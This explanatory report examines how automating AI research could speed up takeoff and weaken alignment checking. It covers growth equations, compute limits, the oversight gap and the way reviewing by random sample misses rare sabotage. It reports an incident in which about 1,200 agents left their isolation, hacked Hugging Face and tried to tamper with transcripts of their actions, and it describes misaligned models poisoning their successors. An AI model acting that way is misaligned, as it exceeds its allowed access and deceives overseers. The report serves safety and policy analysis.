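# Automated AI research as a shared cause of faster takeoff and weaker alignment checking

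## What does the claim say, and what are its parts?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development (R&D), from writing code to choosing and running experiments. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The September paper has 22 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

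People who study AI safety worry about two consequences of automating AI research. AI progress could become much faster, because AI systems can work in great numbers and without rest. People could also end up reading, understanding and checking a smaller share of the research, which would make it easier for a system with the wrong aims to go unnoticed. The combined claim is that automation raises both the chance of a very rapid advance and the chance that nobody corrects a dangerous system during that advance. If that is right, anyone who treats the two as independent will underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

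### The terms

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) divides AI research into roughly four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Each stage can be automated to different degrees, from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers doing everything. The paper's definition covers research on safety as well as research on capabilities, meaning what the systems can do.

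*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the term differently. In it, AI R&D is work that improves capabilities, and automation is any use of AI that accelerates that work. This definition is awkward here because it makes the half of the claim about speed true by definition. The March paper's wording leaves open whether handing work to AI systems speeds anything up, so a company could in principle automate a great deal of work and gain little.

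Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes months or less. The most discussed route at present is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then speed up further research, all on a roughly fixed stock of chips. This could be fast because a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort, usually written r, which must stay above 1 for acceleration to continue.

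An AI system is misaligned, in the sense used here, if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, even if those aims are not malicious. Suppose developers reward a system for passing tests, hoping it will learn to write working programs, and it instead learns to make the tests pass by any means available. That system is misaligned.

Alignment checking, or alignment verification, means finding out whether a system is aligned and whether research on how to align it is sound. Researchers check a system by testing how it behaves, trying to provoke it into misbehaving, or examining its internal workings. To check research, they have to judge experiments, for example by working out whether a new training method removed a model's tendency to deceive or only made the model better at hiding it.

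Human review is narrower than alignment checking. It means that a person reads, understands and approves a piece of code, an experiment or a decision before anyone relies on it. Alignment checking can also use automated tests or other AI systems, so human review could fall a long way without alignment checking getting any worse, provided the AI checkers are good enough. Much of the disagreement about the claim is over whether they are.

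The word "understands" matters too. In their March paper, Chan and Padarath treat oversight as both understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. A manager who approves a change she could not explain has not overseen it.

### The sudden-takeover argument

The claim matters because of an older argument about how an AI system might quickly take control from humanity. Versions of that argument differ, but its core has three premises.

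1. Progress is very fast.
2. The system that results is misaligned.
3. The human response fails, because nobody notices the problem in time or because those who notice cannot correct the system, contain it or switch it off.

The conclusion depends on all three parts. If progress is slow, developers have years to see failures in weaker systems and learn from them. If the system is aligned, a fast takeoff may still be chaotic, but the system does not seize control against its developers' wishes. If the response works, developers catch the misaligned system and retrain it or shut it down.

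This argument does not cover every danger of fast progress. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues also worry about attackers who use AI to make biological weapons, and about a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one, but neither danger requires a misaligned system. The argument also does not cover a slow loss of control over decades.

All three premises must hold, so one way to estimate the risk is to give each a probability and multiply. This is only valid if the probabilities account for correlations between the premises, and automated AI research is a reason to think that fast progress and a failed response tend to occur together.

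### Four causal arrows

The claim has four causal steps, which are easiest to see as arrows in a diagram:

1. Automation speeds progress.
2. Automation weakens checking.
3. Speed itself leaves less time to check.
4. Weaker checking allows more automation.

Automating AI research could speed up progress by adding AI systems to the research workforce, which would then build better AI systems that join it. Toner and colleagues found no agreement on how far this process would go. Among participants with strong views, one camp expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, while the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas.

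The claim is also that automation weakens checking, through a separate mechanism that doesn't require research to go faster. According to the September paper, people who no longer do the work lose "both the opportunities and expertise" to find and fix problems. For example, a researcher who asked for a training program instead of writing it may not know where it is fragile. Toner and colleagues add that researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of today's systems, and they expect a heavily automated process to yield fewer results that a person can follow.

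Faster progress weakens checking by itself. If a company releases a new generation of models every two months instead of every year, its staff have less time to examine each one. Each model may also need more checking. In the March paper, Chan and colleagues point out that individual decisions could have higher stakes when progress is fast, because deciding to build the next model might lead to a much larger jump in ability than it does now.

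The remaining arrow runs from checking back to automation. If a company requires a person to understand every change, its staff's reading time limits how much research it can automate. Relaxing the rule raises that limit. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even where developers dislike the effects. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a red line under which no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear, as Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The red line would limit automation a good deal if approval required someone to understand the change, but very little if it only required someone to click a button.

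### A shared cause and a direct effect

Two of these arrows start at automation, which speeds progress and weakens checking. That makes automation a shared cause, meaning one factor that raises the probability of two premises, so they are not independent. The arrow from speed to checking is a direct effect, in which faster progress further weakens checking.

A power grid in a heat wave has the same structure. Heat makes people turn on their air conditioners, which raises the load, and it also reduces the current that the power lines can safely carry. These two effects happen together because they share a cause. The heavier load also affects the lines directly by warming them further.

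Two hypothetical cases separate the effect of automating AI research from the effect of speeding it up. In the first, AI systems take over all the coding at a laboratory, but a chip shortage holds progress to its present pace. The staff have as much time as before between models, but they no longer write the code, and after a year or two they know it less well, so checking is weaker even though progress is no faster. In the second, progress doubles in pace because a government hires thousands of extra human researchers. They understand their own work, but there is less time to test each model.

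A pause between models gives people time to test, so it helps with the harm caused by speed. It helps much less when staff no longer understand the code, unless they use the pause to relearn it. Requiring people to read and understand more of the code would address the loss of understanding directly, and would probably also slow the research.

Coupling is how strongly faster progress and weaker alignment checking move together because of AI research automation. It could be close to zero or even negative. The March paper lists ways automation might improve oversight. Researchers who spend less time on routine coding could spend more on review. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. The same paper warns that researchers might instead use the time they save to make systems more capable. But if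 the improvements to oversight prevail, automation makes progress faster and the human response better, and an estimate that ignores the link will overstate the risk.

### Misalignment and undetected misalignment

If a system has bad aims, they come from its training: the data, the rewards, and perhaps deliberate tampering. Weak checking does not cause them, so a system that nobody has examined may still be well aligned. A system that many people have examined may be misaligned, though their checks may reveal it.

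Weak checking lets misalignment go unnoticed, which is more serious when AI research is automated than it would be in an ordinary product. A model that has picked up an unintended aim may write the training code, produce some of the training data and grade the practice answers for its successor. It can pass its fault on through all three, either on purpose or through a consistent bias in its work. If developers find the fault in the first model, they can retrain it and stop the fault from spreading. If they miss it, the successor may start with the same fault and more ability, and it may be harder to check. The September paper warns that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones in this way.

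The premises are separate for a single model but not across several generations of models. Weak checking today doesn't change how misaligned today's model is, but it raises the probability that the model three generations on is misaligned. Anyone putting numbers on the argument has to decide which model they mean and avoid counting one failure twice, first as misalignment and again as a failed response.

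An incident in July 2026 involved both kinds of trouble. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount in the September paper that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, and the tampering targeted evidence that a checker would use, though it did not keep the incident secret. The agents were taking a test, not building a successor, so the incident is not an example of one model corrupting the next.

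### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the claim appear, in a way, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often leave this condition out, as a Gizmodo article complains. The condition matters because Good expected the same machine to do the inventing and to supply the method of control. Whether people should trust that method then depends on whether the machine is docile, which is what they wanted to find out.

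OpenAI turned something close to Good's condition into a research plan. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that existing alignment methods depended on such supervision. They planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast amount of computing power. The company promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then, and gave itself four years. AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems and search automatically for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

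In this hopeful version, automation helps with alignment checking. One way this could fail, according to a footnote, is that models might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training. OpenAI has since announced the broader goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted by Toner and colleagues.

Clymer and colleagues raised both concerns together in an April 2025 paper. Toner and colleagues credit that paper with the point that automation could leave people less able to understand and control AI research, and with less time to deal with rapidly improving systems. Participants in their workshop affirmed both concerns. Toner and colleagues add that each concern will grow stronger as automation increases, so they effectively treat automation as a shared cause without calling it one.

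The March 2026 paper turned this into a diagram. In it, the extent of AI research automation affects both AI progress and the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight the research process needs and the oversight it gets. AI progress also affects the gap. These are three of the four arrows. The description of the diagram doesn't mention the fourth, from poor oversight back to further automation, so support for that arrow comes mainly from what Toner and colleagues say about competition. The diagram also doesn't specify whether each effect is an increase or a decrease. The paper proposes the diagram as a guide to what companies and governments should measure.

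By September, both effects had appeared in a paper whose signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They warn that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to respond and that automation could weaken human oversight, "compounding" the first problem. They call the evidence for an explosion "preliminary", mixed and in some cases indirect, and they allow that AI could speed up safety research too. They have less evidence about oversight. They cite a finding that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, and otherwise they reason from how research works. They don't estimate how much oversight is lost for a given amount of automation, though the strength of the link between the two effects depends on that number.

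## How could automating AI research speed up AI progress?

Automating AI research could give a company a far larger workforce than it could hire. In the supplement to their September paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to do 20 million researcher-days of work every day. It can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and on a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Chan and colleagues say the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ.

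The estimate assumes that AI systems are as good at research as human experts, that they cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that all the computing power OpenAI uses to run its models goes to research, leaving none for customers. Even so, a hundredth of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers.

In the feedback loop, automated research systems find better algorithms, better training data and faster code for the company that runs them. Their successors then do more work on each chip, or can do tasks that earlier systems couldn't. Other technologies have similar loops. For example, better chips run better chip-design software. The loop in AI could be stronger because AI systems might eventually do nearly all of the research.

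I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from such a loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the loop may run short of something AI systems can't supply. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how large these effects are compared with the gains from the loop.

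### The equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces new technology, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the level of software, so that when A doubles, a company can get the same results from half the computing. Let E be the amount of research labour. Then, leaving out a constant:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up software progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of software. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software doubles, unless the company adds researchers.

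While people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies hire. Software settles into steady growth when the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. Each doubling of labour therefore produces λ/β doublings of software, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

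Full automation changes this because labour itself becomes software. If a company's software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, although software still improves.

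### A worked example

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Averaging across three subfields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of the current pace from software improvements alone.

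The table compares this case with one in which r is 0.8 (λ of 0.8 and β of 1) and the first doubling takes the same time.

| Doubling of software | Time taken if r is about 1.4 | Time taken if r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 10.3 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 75 months |

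If r is 1.4, software doubles nine times in about a year and a half, and by then it is growing more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If r is 0.8, the same nine doublings take more than six years.

This result measures time from full automation and assumes that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. It also depends on the separate values of λ and β, not only on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers get in each other's way. Several models in this literature cap λ at 1. With that cap and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still fast by ordinary standards.

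The equation also has to fail eventually. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months. That is impossible, so r must drop below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how far software can improve before then.

### Diminishing returns

Ideas get harder to find in most fields. Economists have found that sustaining the same rate of progress in chips, agriculture and drug development took far more researchers over time. AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data, which a company can only do once. The value of r already accounts for this increasing difficulty, so the question is whether r is above 1.

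One way to estimate r is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every 10 months. If software doubles faster than that, r is above 1.

Estimates of software's doubling time vary a lot. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports about 8 months for the efficiency of training language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and about 4 months for the cost of running them, though the second figure includes cheaper hardware. Its overall estimate is about 6 months for both. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, 6 months gives an r of 1.6 and 8 months gives 1.2. Tadepalli focuses on the efficiency of running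 models because it determines how many artificial researchers fit on a given set of chips. He estimates a doubling time of about 9 months and an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval for r of 0.45 to 2.52.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, which matter most here, and its 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two subfields extend well below 1. Tadepalli's comparison includes an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

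All of these estimates come from a period in which companies were also buying far more chips. That may bias r upwards, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones with little. Such improvements would help less if the stock of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and including those would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measure labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which is a crude proxy. They describe the data and assumptions in this debate as "shakier than most people realize".

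The evidence leans towards r being somewhat above 1 for language models, but the error bars include values slightly below 1.

### Computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a software-only loop does not add any. If a million artificial researchers have only as many chips as a thousand human researchers, most may have to wait to run their experiments.

How much automating AI research speeds up progress depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so a company that can easily swap employees for chips should have bought many more chips per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a company can make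 that swap. It is above 1 for inputs that replace each other and below 1 for inputs that complement each other.

They got opposite answers from two measures of computing power. When they measured it as a plain quantity, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace chips quite easily. The second measure was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments need more computing power as models grow, and on this measure the elasticity was about zero. If the second measure is right, adding researchers without running more large experiments would achieve nothing, and a software-only explosion would need conditions so favourable that human researchers could have set one off on their own.

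The study can't settle which answer is right. It has 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

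Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips if they can stay the same size. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the company can't run more of them, because better software makes the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and a larger workforce might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, which seems right.

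Progress may also speed up a lot before a bottleneck limits it. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and computing power can only partly replace each other. In this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. But at that pace a year's progress would take about 12 days, which would be a fast takeoff by most definitions.

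Data could be a similar constraint. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, according to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite. In coding and mathematics, companies have partly replaced this text by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this method better than biology does, because an AI system can quickly test whether a change to a training program worked.

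### Tasks that are hard to automate

Suppose AI systems do 90% of research work almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. Research would then go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI systems become. Human review could be part of that 10%, although the equation above has no term for it.

That equation leaves out hard tasks because it treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, it means that enough first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces it with a model that has many separate research tasks, all of which must be done. In this model, an explosion requires AI systems to become cheaper to run on the tasks they can already do, and to take over new tasks fast enough that the shrinking share left to humans does not hold up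 the rest. It doesn't require every task to be automated.

To measure how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. Counting only the part of the trend that comes from software, he gets a return of 3.45 on this margin, where 1 is the threshold.

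So the cost of running AI researchers is the more likely obstacle in his model, since his estimate of 1.07 barely passes. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both margins passed in 49% of cases. That figure mostly reflects ignorance about how fast models get cheaper to run, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the cases where that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

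The 3.45 figure depends on the strong assumption that a model can do every task shorter than a certain length and none that are longer. But research also includes short tasks that are hard, such as deciding which of two ideas deserves a month of computing time. There is some evidence that AI systems are improving at these. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

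Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where success takes few resources to verify, such as making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as inventing a new design. This could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. If a program uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI systems can at most double its speed. If two necessary steps cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost. AI systems might also become very good at improving benchmark scores in AI research without improving much at the work that most of the economy needs.

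### Training runs and other slow steps

Training a new frontier model can take three months or more. In the worked example, every doubling after the second takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. The equation includes no delay before improvements reach the workforce, so the later doublings are only possible if companies stop waiting for long training runs.

They can do so in two ways. They can keep improving a model they have already trained, through further training on particular skills or better tools around it, or they can use more efficient training methods to shorten each run. Forethought argues that training runs and experiments could both get steadily faster this way. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company must choose between producing the same model in half the time and producing a better model in the same time, and the loop depends on better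 models. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much this tradeoff would slow progress.

### Has progress already accelerated?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With their inputs, progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or staff if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

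They then estimated the actual figure. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported becoming about four times as productive, or about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But they also assume an r of 1. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.9, which counts only labour as an input, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the estimate would just pass it. In a note from METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

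The strongest evidence of a speed-up came in November, when METR published the results of an 11-week study inside Anthropic. METR's researchers had access to confidential research, interviews and test scores from unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this share was uncertain. They found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

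Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they could not explain why it lasted. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the cause. The 1.9 figure is better supported, though it describes the kinds of tasks that are easy to measure.

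Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI can't by itself give Anthropic more chips, so research must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in task length. If the same share applied to Anthropic's scores, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, software progress would be running at roughly 2.6 times its earlier pace.

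Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. In August the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early November the company had written in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's best guess is just below a doubling, with a range that extends to both sides, so reasonable people could disagree.

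Neither result shows that r is above 1. Rodriguez describes a line of test scores that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A sudden increase in the workforce would cause the same change even if r were 0.8 and the gains later faded. A self-sustaining loop should make the line keep getting steeper, but a year of data from one company is too little to distinguish that from a one-time increase. Cotra's most alarming extrapolation, superintelligence within a year, explicitly depends on the acceleration compounding.

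Forecasters have changed their predictions anyway. In August 2025, before this evidence existed, a METR pilot study asked how likely it was that progress in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. Experts' median answer was 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In November 2026, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, brought their predictions forward, mainly because of METR's finding, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Each now expects AI to outperform top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. At the end of that month, the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute was more reserved, saying that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and that people still set research priorities and decide which results to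 pursue.

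## How could automating AI research weaken human checking?

Automation that speeds up research also changes the job of the people who must check whether the research is sound. Chan and colleagues propose a way to describe that change in their March paper.

### The oversight gap

The oversight gap is oversight demand (what the research process needs) minus oversight achieved (what the company provides). Oversight capacity is how much the company could provide, given what its staff understand and the time and tools they have. The gap uses oversight achieved rather than capacity because a company that could check its work may not do so, whether to save money or through neglect.

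Suppose a laboratory's staff make 100 changes a week to its training code, and each change needs an hour of careful reading by a colleague. If colleagues have 120 hours available but spend only 90 of them reading, 10 hours of checking are left undone. AI agents then take over the coding and make 400 changes a week, while the staff, who no longer write code, have 300 hours for reading. If each change still needs an hour, at least 100 hours of checking are left undone. If the agents make so few mistakes that half an hour is enough, the changes need 200 hours of reading, which the staff have time to do. But if the staff still read for only 90 hours a week, 110 hours of checking are left undone.

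So the effect of automation depends on several quantities that can move in different directions. Chan and colleagues list these mechanisms:

| | Narrows the gap | Widens the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for oversight | AI systems may make fewer errors than people | AI systems may make more errors than people; they produce more code, experiments and decisions to review; each decision has higher stakes when progress is fast |
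| Capacity and achievement | Staff have more time to check; agents leave fuller logs than people do; companies can monitor agents constantly; automated tools may check better or more cheaply | Staff lose hands-on knowledge; results may be hard to follow, for example if they use new mathematics; companies may employ fewer researchers; time pressure makes people careless; staff may give agents instructions and not supervise them |

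These are possibilities, and we would have to measure them to know which side is larger. Of the ways Chan and colleagues propose to track oversight, the most direct and most laborious is to go back over AI-generated work and count the defects at each level of review.

### How much is there to read?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the amount of work AI systems produce will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. People who study oversight have long worried about the difficulty, because experts might be unable to understand the work. Agents' full logs help with checking only if somebody, or something trustworthy, reads them.

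*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that AI agents could produce about 10,000 times as much text as human researchers can read, counting a word as one token. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, together they produce 864 billion tokens a day, or roughly a trillion. If 1,000 researchers each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, together they read 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. For the researchers to cover everything, summaries would have to reduce a 100,000-word book to ten words.

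The estimate overstates how much researchers could check. It assumes that they read for 40 hours a week, which would leave no time for other work, and that they read 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose and too fast for checking code.

The figures for the agents are less certain. The chipmaker NVIDIA reported the speed of 1,000 tokens a second for one model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The benchmark runs behind the September supplement's estimate of OpenAI's capacity suggest a much lower speed, about 17 tokens a second if 500,000 tokens took a full eight hours. In the recorded talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen attributes the figure of 10,000 agents to OpenAI's plans for AI "research interns", which the company does not expect to be fully autonomous.

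The table shows how the result changes with the speed and number of agents. For illustration, the last column assumes that only 1% of the tokens are worth a person's time.

| Agents | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per day | Multiple of what 1,000 people can read | Multiple if 1% is worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.5 billion | 18 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 15 billion | 175 | 1.8 |
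| 100,000 | 17 | 150 billion | 1,750 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 864 billion | 10,000 | 100 |

At the lower speed, Lermen's ratio falls from 10,000 to 175. But a large company could still produce a trillion tokens a day, which is about a tenth of the supplement's figure for OpenAI and would take about 670,000 of the slower agents.

The share of the agents' output worth reading matters at least as much as their speed. Much of that output is likely to be reasoning, abandoned drafts and messages from failed runs, which a reviewer could mostly skip. If 1% is worth reading, about 1,750 full-time readers could keep up with 10,000 agents at the lower speed, which would be expensive but not absurd. However, if the agents choose the 1%, they decide what people see. A reviewer who gets only the final report won't know if nine other runs gave a different answer.

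The ratio also grows. Lermen assumes that the number of agents rises in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which has doubled about every seven months, and calculates that a ratio of 10,000 would reach about a million by 2030. At the same rate, the lower ratio of 175 would reach 10,000 in about three and a half years. If companies give a steady share of new chips to research, slower agents would therefore only delay the problem.

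Managers of human researchers also read very little of what their staff produce. If a research director has 500 staff who each write 5,000 words of code, notes and messages a week, and she spends five hours a week reading, she sees 3% of it. She sees none of their private reasoning. A laboratory can run well like this, so the fact that people read only a small share of the work doesn't by itself show that oversight has failed.

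Human checking works because each piece of code has an author who understood it and can answer questions about it. The legible share is the fraction of research output that some responsible person has read and could explain. In the director's laboratory it may be close to 100%, even though she has read and could explain only 3% herself. When agents write the code, no person understands it from having written it, so the legible share falls to the fraction people read. 10,000 copies of one model are also likely to share a blind spot, whereas human authors make different mistakes from one another.

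Chan and colleagues compare AI-assisted oversight to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly, the low-level instructions that a chip runs. Developers seldom read the low-level code that a compiler generates from their programs, which is usually safe because the compiler follows fixed rules and its bugs are rare. An agent, by contrast, has to guess what a request in ordinary English leaves out. The comparison therefore justifies leaving agents' work unread only on tasks where agents are about as dependable as a compiler.

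People can also read a random sample, and the sample size they need hardly depends on the total number of changes. If 1% of changes contain a flaw, a reviewer who reads 300 random changes has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits based on this principle, in which independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. But if an agent has sabotaged one change out of 100,000, the same reviewer has a 0.3% chance of seeing it.

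Lermen's calculation therefore shows that people can't rely on reading to find a rare, well-placed flaw. They may still be able to find common flaws in a very large amount of work, if they recognise a flaw when they see it.

### Loss of practice

People who stop doing a job lose some of the knowledge they need to supervise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, mostly with examples from industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant by hand.

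An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He also has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the plant then needs unusual actions that take more skill than normal operation.

The operator's understanding of the plant fades too. According to Bainbridge, people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were "riding on their skills" from earlier manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have.

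Today's senior AI researchers are in a similar position, because they learned by writing training code and finding out why it failed. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who didn't, and were not significantly faster on average.

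Checking AI research is easier than supervising an industrial plant in one way and harder in another. A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas a company can usually pause a training run for a week. Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. But an operator can compare a temperature with its target value, while nobody knows in advance what a new experiment should find.

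Loss of skill between generations of staff takes years, so it would matter little if a fast takeoff came while today's researchers were still working. Researchers' knowledge of a particular codebase can go out of date much faster, especially if agents rewrite large parts of it every month, so this loss matters more in a takeoff that lasts months.

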